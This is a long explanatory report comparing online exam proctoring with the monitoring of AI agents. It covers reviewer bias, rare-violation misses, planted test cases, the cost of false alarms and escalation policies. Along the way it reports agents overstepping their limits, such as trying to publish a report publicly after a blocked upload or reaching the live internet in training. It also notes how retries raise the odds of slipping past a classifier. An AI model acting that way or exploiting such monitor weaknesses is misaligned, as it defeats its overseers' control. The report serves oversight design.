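With a 1% false-alarm rate, 100,000 honest sessions produce 1,000 false alerts. Proctors would uphold about 500 of them under the old guidelines and 290 under the new ones.

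The new guidelines may also have led proctors to clear more people who had cheated. Proctors rejected 9% of the alerts that the software actually raised before the revision and 13% afterwards. The next table assumes that the software also correctly flagged 1,000 copy-typers, an invented number, and that proctors rejected those alerts at the same two rates.

| | No review | Old guidelines | New guidelines |
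|---|---|---|---|
| **False alerts upheld** | 1,000 | 500 | 290 |
| **Correct alerts upheld** | 1,000 | 910 | 870 |
| **Share of upheld alerts that are correct** | 50% | 65% | 75% |

On these assumptions, review clears 210 honest people but also lets 40 more cheats go. That looks worthwhile for an exam, but a quarter of the flags that reviewers uphold are still wrong.

The 40 could be much too high, because nobody knows which genuine alerts were correct. Suppose that 18% of them were false, that proctors rejected these as often as the fake ones, and that they never rejected a correct alert. They would then have rejected 9% of genuine alerts under the old guidelines (18% × 50%) and 13% under the new ones (18% × 71%), which matches what happened. In that case, the revision didn't make proctors dismiss any more cheats. But if every genuine alert was correct, it made them dismiss another 4% of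 the cheats. The data fit both possibilities, and only planted or confirmed cases of copy-typing could show which is right.

The figures of 500 and 290 are probably too low. The software's scores for the sessions in the experiments were very far from the alert threshold, so these people were typing quite normally. In practice, a false alarm involves someone whose typing does resemble copying, which a proctor may find harder to dismiss. The improvement between the experiments is also less certain than it looks, since they used different sessions almost six months apart, and something other than the guidelines may have changed.

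#### Differences by nationality

Belzak and colleagues compared the three largest groups of test takers. The table shows how often proctors rejected the fake alerts, with the number of test takers in parentheses.

| Test takers | Old guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| **American, Canadian and French** | 68% (25) | 87% (30) |
| **Chinese** | 18% (28) | 71% (17) |
| **Indian** | 40% (15) | 58% (19) |

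Under the old guidelines, proctors upheld 82% of the fake alerts against Chinese test takers and 32% of those against Western ones. If the software flags 1% of honest test takers in every group, proctors would uphold alerts against 82 of every 10,000 honest Chinese test takers and 32 of every 10,000 honest Western ones. The new guidelines would reduce these numbers to 29 and 13, but the number for Indian test takers would still be 42.

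The groups are small. The improvement was statistically significant only for Chinese test takers, and in the second experiment only Indian test takers still did significantly worse than Western ones. The remaining gap for Chinese test takers could also be real, since 17 people are too few to rule it out. The researchers suspect that the gaps come from a mismatch between proctors and test takers, as 70% of the proctors came from the Americas or Europe and only 13% from Asia, but they didn't test this explanation.

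Reviewers of AI agents could have similar prejudices about particular models, for instance after reading that one cheats a lot. A company can check for this by attaching fake flags to clean transcripts from several models, or avoid it by hiding the models' names from reviewers.

### Approving an agent's commands one by one

The Duolingo proctors mostly erred by believing the software's accusations. The paid testers in Anthropic's permission test made the opposite mistake, refusing only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, while the auto mode classifier refused 89%. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have caught only six more commands, for a total of 943 out of 1,053, or 89.6%.

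The testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. But the testers probably got used to approving.

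People who use the product for their own work seem to have the same habit. They approve 97% of permission prompts, which is weak evidence by itself because most commands are harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts. Perhaps they read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them and more depends on each one, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

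The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how well a dedicated reviewer would perform. The testers were trying to complete a coding job, and the prompts interrupted them. Nothing marked the dangerous command as suspicious, and they had to judge it on the spot. Someone who reviews flagged transcripts has no other task, can read the whole session, and knows that a monitor flagged it. They may catch far more, but the Duolingo results suggest they may also accept the monitor's flags too readily.

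Anthropic used this study of its own product to justify making auto mode the default, but it doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't compare people's false-alarm rate with the classifier's. Anthropic also reports that, among real user sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the study's result but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

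### Why people miss rare violations

Dedicated reviewers also miss a lot when they seldom see a real case. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target that appeared in either 50% or 1% of them. People missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in many other tasks, including searches for driving hazards and for weapons in baggage scans.

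Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experienced hospital radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the radiologists' ordinary work, where only about 1% of images showed cancer even with these additions. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. In the laboratory, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible enough to find.

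The two settings differed in other ways. For example, the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study. But they presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- **Stopping early.** People who rarely find anything give up on each image sooner.
- **Demanding more evidence.** When targets are rare, people are less willing to call something ambiguous a target. This causes more misses but fewer false alarms.
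- **Looking for the wrong things.** People direct their attention to features of the targets they see often. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.
- **Mind wandering.** Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, regularly asked 60 people during a search task whether they had been thinking about something else. Their answers accounted for most of the effect. The researchers still think that rarity has some direct effect, partly because so much earlier work points to one.

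However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Reading a transcript also differs from searching an image, so the size of the effect could be quite different for people who review agents.

#### The monitor's precision affects the reviewer

For a reviewer who reads only flagged transcripts, the violation rate that matters is the share of flags that are real violations, which is the monitor's precision. In the earlier examples, precision fell from 25% to 1.6% or less as violations became rarer. A monitor that raises many false alarms therefore wastes reviewers' time and may make them miss more real violations.

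Lowering the monitor's threshold could then reduce the share of violations caught. If the monitor flags 80% of violations with high precision, and reviewers miss 12% of those, as the radiologists did in the laboratory, the whole process catches 70% (0.80 × 0.88). If a lower threshold raises the monitor's detection rate to 90% but produces so many false alarms that reviewers miss 30%, as in the clinic, the process catches 63% (0.90 × 0.70). These miss rates come from mammography and may not apply to transcripts, but a company that adjusts its threshold should at least measure the reviewers' detection rate as well as the monitor's.

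Expectations may also explain why the Duolingo proctors and Anthropic's testers made opposite mistakes. The proctors upheld about nine in ten genuine alerts, so they were used to alerts being correct. The testers had probably seen only harmless commands. Neither study tested this, but it suggests that reviewers will believe false flags if the monitor is usually right and dismiss correct ones if it is usually wrong.

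### Choices for reviewing AI agents

#### What evidence to require

The Duolingo results favor letting reviewers uphold a flag only if they find evidence that the monitor's score doesn't already reflect. This rule is easier to apply to agents than to test takers because the log usually contains the action itself. The rule could require reviewers to name the step where the agent went off task and the instruction or permission it exceeded, and agreeing with the monitor's explanation shouldn't be enough.

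A strict rule will sometimes lead reviewers to dismiss a real violation that is hard to prove, especially if it consists of many small steps that each look harmless. A third option besides upholding or rejecting a flag helps with transcripts that look wrong but contain no clear violation. The company could set these aside and compare them with other sessions by the same agent. Exam providers can do this too, but they have far fewer sessions per test taker than a company has per agent.

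A second reviewer is a less reliable safeguard than it may seem, because people who see the same misleading alert probably won't err independently. If their errors were independent and each person upheld 29% of false flags, both would uphold the same one only 8% of the time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the same problem in searches for rare targets, citing earlier work which found that when one person misses a target, the other tends to miss it too.

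#### How long to work

None of these studies establishes how long someone can review transcripts before their judgment suffers. The drop after 50 prompts occurred among people who were busy with other work, so 50 isn't a sensible limit for dedicated reviewers. A company could find its own limit by spreading planted violations across the working day and checking whether reviewers miss more of the later ones. Until it has that data, short sessions are an easy precaution against mind wandering.

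Slowing reviewers down probably won't help much. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed in experiments on rare targets. Making people wait before answering didn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect, and neither did using an eye tracker to show them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at.

The number of flags matters as well as the hours. In the earlier example with 1,000 sessions, the monitor raised 65 flags, of which 16 were correct. Trained exam proctors take 47 minutes per review. At that rate, reviewing all 65 flags would take about 51 hours. A team with only 10 hours could either review about 13 flags properly, which would include roughly three violations, or rush through all 65. It would do better to review the 13 with the highest scores and report that nobody read the rest. The company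 would then know how many flags nobody had reviewed, unlike the universities that assumed their instructors were reviewing every alert.

#### Whether to show the monitor's verdict

Hiding the monitor's verdict from reviewers would stop it from influencing them, but it would also slow them down, because the monitor can point to the suspicious step in a long transcript. One compromise is to have reviewers record their own judgment first, then see what the monitor flagged and change their answer if they missed something. If the company keeps both answers, it can see how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the flag and check whether they were right to.

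This works only if the reviewer can't infer the verdict from having received the transcript, so the company would have to mix in some transcripts that the monitor didn't flag. Adding 65 to the 65 flagged ones would double the reviewers' work and cut the share of real violations from 25% to about 12%, which could make reviewers miss more. It would also be a slow way to find violations the monitor missed, since the example has only four in 935 unflagged sessions. Smaller teams may be better off showing reviewers the suspicious step but not the score or the monitor's explanation. No experiment described here compared these options, so a company should try them on planted cases first.

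The wording of the question may matter too. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, the low-prevalence effect was greatly reduced when people had to pick the item that looked most like a target instead of saying whether a target was present. Reviewers could similarly be required to name the most suspicious step in every transcript. But someone still has to decide whether that step is a violation, and Becker and colleagues cite a later experiment in which the effect returned when people had to make this kind of second decision.

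#### How to mix in planted cases

Planting violations can show how many real ones reviewers miss, and it may also help them miss fewer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was inserting short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports a similar experiment with airport screeners, whose improvement lasted after the banned objects became rare again.

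Airports already do something like this routinely. Many countries require a system that adds fake weapons to the images of real bags on the screener's display and notifies the screener afterwards that the weapon was fake.

Becker and colleagues tested whether scattering the planted targets would work as well as concentrating them. They added 50 images with targets to a set of 250 in which 10% had one, and this helped people find more of the targets in the original set. The gain depended on which kind of target they planted. In one experiment with two kinds, the detection rate for the kind planted more often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other kind, it rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In another experiment, people got no better at finding a kind of target that was never planted.

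This is a reason for a company that monitors agents to plant many kinds of violations and keep adding new ones. If it plants only data thefts, reviewers may get better at noticing them but still miss an agent that quietly weakens a security setting.

Planted targets may also cause more false alarms. Chen and Howe's two laboratory experiments compared one person who saw many planted targets with a pair who saw none, keeping the total workload the same. In the more realistic experiment, the planted targets led people to report more real targets but also more that weren't there. The researchers found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from non-targets, and they didn't recommend a clinical trial. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but their task was so easy that false alarms were very rare.

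A company should therefore plant innocent transcripts as well, with fake flags like Duolingo's. Some of them should have scored close to the threshold, since obviously innocent ones are too easy to clear.

If a reviewer reads 50 flagged transcripts a week and one contains a real violation, adding ten planted violations would raise the share of violations from 2% to 18%. It would also increase the workload by a fifth, or more if the company also planted innocent transcripts. After ten weeks, the company would have results for 100 planted violations. If the reviewer caught 80 of them, the 95% interval for the detection rate would be about 71% to 87%.

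The company can tell a reviewer that a transcript was planted when the reviewer tries to escalate it, so that nobody investigates something that never happened. In the hospital study, Evans and colleagues told a radiologist that a case was planted only when the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it. The company should also tell reviewers about the planted transcripts they missed. The plants in Becker's experiments helped even without feedback, but people who received feedback found more targets.

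## Acting on a flag and the cost of being wrong

When a reviewer upholds a flag, a university can warn the student, void the exam or open a misconduct case, all of which are hard on a student who did nothing wrong. A company that monitors an AI agent can often block a single action and let the agent continue. A false-alarm rate that would be unacceptable in an exam can therefore be barely noticeable in an agent's session.

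### What false alarms cost students

#### Tilburg's backlog

Tilburg University in the Netherlands began using Proctorio for some online exams in 2020. According to Univers' *Three thousand official reports and a general pardon*, invigilators filed 3,425 official reports of irregularities that year, compared with 408 in 2019. Nicola Jägers, who chaired the law school's examination board, said the vast majority were false alarms. For example, sunlight on an identity card could stop the camera from reading it.

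An invigilator had already looked at each irregularity and dismissed the trivial ones, so these reports weren't raw software flags. The student could then respond, and an examination board decided whether to issue a warning or void the exam.

At the school of economics and management, students sometimes didn't learn for a month that someone had reported them. Staff often advised students to register for the resit immediately, to be safe, so some may have prepared to retake an exam they had passed. Eventually the backlog grew so large that the board declared a general pardon and accepted the exams of everyone still waiting after a certain date, presumably including some who had cheated. Too many false alarms can therefore waste time and also let real violations through.

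Proctoring also put pressure on students who were never reported. The chair of the school's board said the extra rules gave students more ways to do something wrong by accident, which added to the usual exam stress.

#### The California bar exam

California held its first remote bar exam, the test for a license to practice law, in October 2020. Of the 9,301 candidates, 8,920 took the exam online, according to the State Bar of California. ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations* reports how many of them came under suspicion.

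| Stage | Candidates | Share of the previous stage | Share of online candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Took the exam online** | 8,920 | | |
| **Flagged for review** | 3,190 | 36% | 36% |
| **Received a violation notice** | 432 | 14% | 4.8% |
| **Notice upheld by January 8, 2021** | 47 | 11% | 0.5% |

Six cases were still pending on that date. ABA Journal's *California releases bar exam results* also reports that the bar had not affirmed 376 notices, which leaves three notices unaccounted for in the published figures.

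Only 1.5% of the flags had led to an upheld violation, or 1.7% if all six pending cases were also upheld. More of the flags may have pointed to real violations, because the bar required "clear and convincing evidence" and would have dropped violations it couldn't prove. But the 47 candidates with upheld violations hadn't necessarily cheated. The upheld offenses in Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021) include having food or drink in the exam area, leaving the camera's view, and keeping an electronic device nearby.

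A notice was serious even if the bar later withdrew it. According to ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review*, candidates could receive a zero for the whole exam and a negative mark on the character evaluation for new lawyers. Reginald Dulaney received a notice in December for using an electronic device, a phone he had used to call for help after his laptop crashed during the first essay.

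It is unclear whether anyone watched the videos before the notices went out. The bar described an initial staff review, but Erin Joyce, a lawyer for some of the candidates, said the bar skipped it to save time and "panicked so many applicants unnecessarily". Either way, the bar accused people before deciding whether the evidence was clear and convincing. Deciding that first would have been kinder and probably no more work.

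New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 remote candidates, or 0.25%. California's rate of notices was 19 times as high. Californians probably didn't cheat that much more, since each state decided for itself what counted as a violation, and some may have ignored things like a glance away from the screen.

#### Dartmouth's computer logs

Dartmouth's medical school relied on computer logs instead of video, so its mistake is especially relevant to AI agents. In March 2021 it charged 17 students with cheating because data from Canvas, the website that hosts its course materials, seemed to show activity during closed-book remote exams. The New York Times covered the case in *Dartmouth medical school drops online cheating cases against students* (2021). The school soon dropped seven cases, after at least two students argued that Canvas had produced the activity automatically. The Press Herald reports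 that a committee recommended three expulsions and seven lesser sanctions for the other ten. In June the dean dismissed all the charges and apologized, citing new information from the company behind Canvas.

The newspaper had tested the software and found that a student's device could generate Canvas activity while nobody was using it. The log entries were genuine, but they didn't show that a person had opened anything. Some of the students may have cheated, but experts thought it would be hard to identify them from this kind of data.

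The accused students also had little chance to point this out. Some said they had less than 48 hours to respond, never received the complete logs, and had two minutes to speak at an online hearing. The dean had earlier defended the process as fair and said the students received all the data behind the charges. EFF concluded that schools looking for technical evidence of cheating also need technical expertise, due process and a way to appeal.

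An agent's log can mislead reviewers in the same way. If a scheduled program or a second agent uses the same account, its actions may be logged as the monitored agent's. Before treating an entry as misconduct, a reviewer could restore the computer to its earlier state and check whether the entry appears without the agent running. Dartmouth could have run a similar test with an idle laptop before it charged anyone.

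### Group differences in software flags

Some groups of students face more false alarms than others. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) studied exams taken by 357 students in four large science courses at the University of Louisville, which used Respondus Monitor. The software flags a student when it can't detect a face. The study used photographs to group the students by skin tone.

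| Average per exam | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium skin (187) | Lighter skin (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flags of any kind** | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| **Flags for a missing face** | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| **Share of exam time flagged** | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| **Share of exam time with a face detected** | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Women with darker skin fared worst, with 5.6 times as many flags as women with lighter skin, though that group included only 24 people. Overall, men and women received similar numbers of flags.

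More flags would be justified if these students had cheated more, so the researchers watched the 298 videos still available. They saw possible cheating in 12, with no significant difference between groups, and none of the 12 students was Black. In this sample, the software had given eight of the 12 its lowest priority for instructor review, while giving higher priority to many students who did not look suspicious.

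The study covers one product in one semester, and a video can't show every kind of cheating. The study also doesn't show how many students the flags harmed, because the researchers had no data on what instructors did with each flag. In Louisville's formal misconduct cases, the software provided supporting evidence only three times. Still, Burgess and colleagues found that proctoring software flagged certain skin tones more readily.

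#### How the vendor responded

Respondus attributes the problem mostly to lighting. In *Algorithm Fairness and Respondus Monitor Proctoring*, Klum and Smetters (2022) ran the company's software on 45,186 public videos of people answering questions. The software wrongly reported a missing face in 92 of them, or 0.2%. Its error rate was significantly higher for people with the darkest skin in dark videos, but not in normally lit ones. A 2025 update reports 18 errors on the same videos.

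The drop from 92 to 18 is less impressive than it looks, because Respondus said in 2022 that it would start testing new versions of its software on these videos. It may have fixed the errors on this set without improving as much on others. Apollo Research kept some of its attacks secret from Anthropic to avoid the same problem. The videos also aren't of exams, and Klum and Smetters acknowledge that nobody in them rests their head on their hands, as students often do.

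Lighting doesn't fully explain the Louisville results. Students with darker skin were somewhat more likely to have the light behind or beside them, but the researchers found no overall link between the direction of the light and the number of flags. Even if lighting were the whole cause, a student with dark skin in a badly lit room would still face more suspicion than a classmate with light skin in the same room.

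Some universities stopped relying on these flags. Columbus State Community College told its instructors not to use them when considering misconduct, and to use test scores instead to decide which videos to review. Respondus turned off face detection for all users at the University of Alabama because of concerns about the feature, according to the university's *Important Respondus Monitor Announcement*.

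Discrimination can be hard to prove in an individual case. A student at VU Amsterdam complained that Proctorio had failed to recognize her face because of her dark skin. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights first found the claim plausible but eventually accepted the university's explanation that her login problems had other causes, including her glasses and a poor connection. However, the university had taken seven months to deal with her complaint, and the institute attributed that delay to racial discrimination. The university apologized.

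### European law on exam monitoring

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI exam monitoring as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the relevant text, which covers AI meant for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests" at all levels of education. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must meet requirements such as standards for training data and technical documentation.

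The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties for exam monitoring to December 2, 2027. A product already in use by then falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design does not change. Whether a public university counts as a public authority probably depends on the country.

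A vendor might also claim the act's exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a preparatory task for a human assessment. Vendors often say that their software raises flags and people make the decisions. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and software that scores a student's behavior may well do that. A vendor that claims the exemption has to document its reasoning and register the system.

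This part of the act protects students and doesn't apply to a monitor that reads an AI agent's actions. But such a monitor also reads what employees ask the agent to do. If a company used that to evaluate those employees, the monitor could fall under a separate high-risk category for monitoring workers.

### Blocking an agent's action and letting it retry

Anthropic's auto mode shows how mild the response to an agent can be. When it blocks a dangerous action, the agent receives a refusal with the reason in place of the action's normal result, and nothing needs undoing because the action never ran. The agent is also told to look for a safer way to reach the goal and not to work around the block, so it tries something else or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve the agent's actions. If the agent is running unattended, the program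 ends the session instead.

In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff, an agent's upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next. If the report had been harmless and the user had wanted it public, the mistaken block would only have made the user answer one unnecessary question.

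Returning the refusal to the agent keeps the time lost to false alarms low. In the earlier example with one million actions, the classifier raised about 4,000 false alarms. If each one delays the agent by 30 seconds, the total is 33 hours of computer time. If a person had to investigate each one for an hour, it would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

A false alarm also does the agent no lasting harm. It doesn't wait a month for a grade, and no record of the block follows it to the next job. The people who use the agent can still lose time. An unattended agent that reaches the limit at midnight may waste the rest of the night, and the safer way to do a task may be slower.

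Retries are riskier when the agent is doing something dangerous, because they give it more chances to get past the classifier. The classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions. If an agent tried three such actions and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one would get through would be 43% (1 − 0.83³). The actual chance is probably lower for repeated attempts, because the classifier also takes the agent's earlier commands as input. Three blocked attempts at the same thing are more worrying than three unrelated blocks, and a company should review them even if the agent goes on to finish its task honestly.

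The classifier's refusal is also a firmer response than that of Caveon's proctors, because it prevents the violation. The proctors usually just gave a warning and let the exam continue.

### When people switch off the checks

Even cheap interruptions can become expensive if people get tired of them. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve each command, and nearly all of those commands were harmless. For the user, that's much like a monitor that raises a false alarm about almost everything. Anthropic's figures, published in August 2026, show how people responded:

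- 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.
- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval. This share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

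Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, although it isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only those who had written a rule.

Anthropic used these figures to argue for auto mode. They don't show why people turned the checks off, and some may have been working on an isolated computer where an agent could do little damage. But one customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to skip the checks. Since then, the classifier has blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions.

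Making a monitor more sensitive can backfire if the extra false alarms lead people to switch it off. Suppose a sensitive monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions when it is on, but annoyed users turn it off in a quarter of sessions. If dangerous actions are equally common in those sessions, it catches only 71% overall (0.75 × 0.95). A less sensitive monitor that catches 83% and stays on in every session would do better. This is another reason to follow GovAI's advice to report how much of the agents' work the monitor covers.

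Universities also weaken checks that raise too many false alarms. After receiving a large number of reports, Tilburg made Proctorio less sensitive to certain sounds. The Flemish universities did much the same with their exam app.

Auto mode partly addresses the problem by ignoring the broadest approval rules while it is on. It also has a few absolute rules, such as one against sending secrets to an outside site, which the classifier enforces even if the user asks for an exception. A user with a legitimate reason to break one of these rules has to run the command manually or leave auto mode. Running it manually is better because the monitor stays on for everything else.

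### Pausing a model

Blocking an action affects only that action, but a finding that the model itself is misaligned affects every session that uses the model. The company may have to stop training the model, withdraw it or delay its release. If the finding is wrong, the company could waste months of work by hundreds of people, whereas a university that wrongly expels a student harms one person.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows how disruptive a response can be even without such a finding. On September 20, an agent in a training run reached the public internet, although it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. In an explanation quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said its safety case (its argument that the training was safe enough to run) had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that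 training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further.

Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The full pause may have been shorter, because Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the decision came just hours after a separate disclosure on September 25. The first few days therefore probably affected only one run.

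The agent really had reached the internet, so this wasn't a false alarm. The incident disproved an assumption that OpenAI relied on for its other training runs, which was reason enough to stop them without establishing why the agent had done it. This distinction is useful when someone has to decide quickly, because it is much easier to show that a safeguard failed than that a model has bad intentions.

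OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets out a rule for urgent alerts. When the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI hasn't said how much such a pause would cost, but the document describes the "great cost and delays" of securing the company's research computers after an earlier incident.

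California's bar required clear evidence of a violation before it would punish anyone, whereas OpenAI stops flagged activity unless there is clear evidence of a false alarm. Both rules make sense, because a punishment can permanently harm an innocent person, while a short pause mostly delays work and an agent that has broken out could do a lot of harm in an hour.

### Matching the response to the evidence

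The same reasoning can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is right, *B* the harm that a response prevents if it is, and *C* the harm that the response causes if the flag is wrong. Responding is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a dangerous command would do 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary retry, a 0.1% chance that the flag is right is enough to justify blocking the command. If wrongly expelling a student is ten times as bad as letting a cheat go, the university should be at least 91% sure the student cheated before expelling them. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but a rough guess is often enough to show that a flag justifies one response and not another. Most flags are wrong when violations are rare, so a flag alone will seldom justify a drastic response.

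One possible scale for AI agents looks like this:

| Response | Evidence needed | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Block one action and explain why** | The monitor's flag | One retry |
| **Ask the user** | Repeated blocks, or an action that nobody can undo | An interruption |
| **Stop the session and keep its log** | Several attempts at the same forbidden result, or one attempt to disable the monitor | The rest of that session's work |
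| **Suspend the model's access to certain tools or data** | A person has confirmed a violation in the log | Slower work for everyone who needs that access |
| **Pause all work with the model** | A likely serious breach that nobody can quickly rule out, or proof that an essential safeguard failed | Days or weeks of research |
| **Conclude that the model is misaligned** | Similar behavior in repeated tests, after ruling out innocent explanations | Retraining, a delayed release, and a search for a fault that may not exist |

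OpenAI has also used a response between suspending some access and pausing everything. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a single long-running model after seeing new kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed, then used those failures to build new tests.

The actions in the last two rows of the table need different kinds of evidence. A pause is provisional, so a company can begin one while it is still unsure, but it should require better evidence to continue as the harm from the pause grows. A deadline for the next decision helps. Tilburg's reports were also provisional, and much of the harm they did came from students waiting so long for an answer.

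Reviewers should take longer to reach a conclusion about the model's motives. They first need to rule out less sinister reasons for a dangerous action, such as overeager help, an honest mistake or planted instructions. Replaying the session without a web page that might have misled the agent can help. At least one reviewer should try to make the strongest case for an innocent explanation. The agent's own account may be unreliable, and unlike the students at Dartmouth, the agent has no lawyer or newspaper to look for mistakes in the accusation. The company can keep blocking the dangerous action in the meantime, because the block is justified whatever the agent's reason was.

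## Whether being watched prevents cheating

Proctoring can prevent cheating without catching anyone, as long as students think it might catch them. Suppose a student expects to gain *G* from cheating and to lose *L* if caught, and thinks the chance of being caught is *q*. Cheating looks worthwhile only if *G* is greater than *qL*. If the loss would be 20 times the gain, a student who puts the chance above 5% has good reason to stay honest. This calculation doesn't include the actual detection rate, so software that detects almost nothing could still deter students. Students at Twente believed that proctoring deters cheating, although Proctorio flagged none of the six who cheated there.

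Proctoring deters cheating only while students believe they are likely to be caught. Balash, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Examiners*, surveyed 102 students who had taken proctored exams online, and 61% agreed that they could still cheat if they wanted to. In another survey, cited in *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19*, 58% of 106 students thought that online proctoring encourages honesty. These results are compatible because a student can think that cheating is possible but too risky. Neither survey measured whether students actually cheated, so many researchers have compared exam scores with and without proctoring, on the assumption that cheating raises scores.

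### Exam scores with and without proctoring

*Examining the Effect of Proctoring on Online Test Scores* (Alessio, Malay and colleagues, 2017) compared the quiz scores of 147 students in nine sections of an online medical terminology course at Miami University in Ohio. Scores averaged 74% on quizzes with video proctoring and 89% on quizzes without it. After adjustment for the difficulty and length of the quizzes, the gap was 17 points, with an interval of about 15 to 20. Proctored students used 20% of the allotted time, compared with 41% for unproctored students.

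But the instructors chose whether to proctor, so the proctored sections may also have differed in other ways. Of the 180 students who enrolled, 22 dropped the course and another 11 didn't complete all the quizzes. If students who had planned to cheat left the proctored sections, the remaining students would have been more honest even if the camera changed nobody's behavior.

The same researchers then ran a better-designed study of the course, *Interaction of Proctoring and Student Major on Online Test Performance* (Alessio, Malay and colleagues, 2018). In it, 97 students took two quizzes with proctoring and two without, in an order that varied between sections. Students didn't know for certain which quizzes would have proctoring until they began, so they couldn't prepare differently for the proctored ones. The difference in scores wasn't statistically significant on the first two quizzes,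 but on the last two, which covered harder material, scores were 7 and 9 points higher without proctoring. That is about half the gap in the earlier study, although the quizzes and the software weren't identical in the two studies.

Even a reliable gap doesn't show how many students cheated. Let *c* be the share of students whom proctoring stops from cheating, *g* the points each of them would have gained, and *s* the points that proctoring costs the average student for other reasons, such as stress. Then:

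gap = *cg* + *s*

A gap of 9 points between unproctored and proctored scores could mean that proctoring stopped 45% of students from gaining 20 points each by cheating, or 30% from gaining 30. It could also mean that nobody would have cheated and being on camera lowered everyone's score by 9 points. If cheating doesn't raise scores, there may be no gap.

Researchers also disagree about whether the average is the right comparison. Newton has argued that higher averages in unproctored exams are evidence of cheating. Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Reply to Newton*, answer that a university can offset a higher average by making the exam harder or moving the grade boundaries, and that it matters more whether online and in-person exams measure learning in a similar way. That is a reasonable defense of unproctored exams as a measure of learning, but it doesn't settle how many students cheated, because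 the ranking of students would stay the same if everyone gained ten points by cheating.

### Other explanations for lower scores

#### Different students

The simplest way to rule out differences between students is to test the same students with and without a proctor, as Alessio and colleagues did in 2018. According to *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19*, Vazquez, Chiang and Sarmiento-Barbieri (2021) also did this, in field experiments with 426 students in a classroom course and 83 in an online course. Scores were 11% higher on average without a proctor.

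Random assignment is another solution. Karim, Kaminsky and Behrend (2014) randomly assigned 295 paid online workers to take a test with online proctoring or with only an honor code, and found less cheating with proctoring. Such an experiment can still give a biased result if many people quit when they learn about the camera. The participants also had no degree at stake, so their temptation to cheat may have been quite different from a student's.

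#### A locked browser

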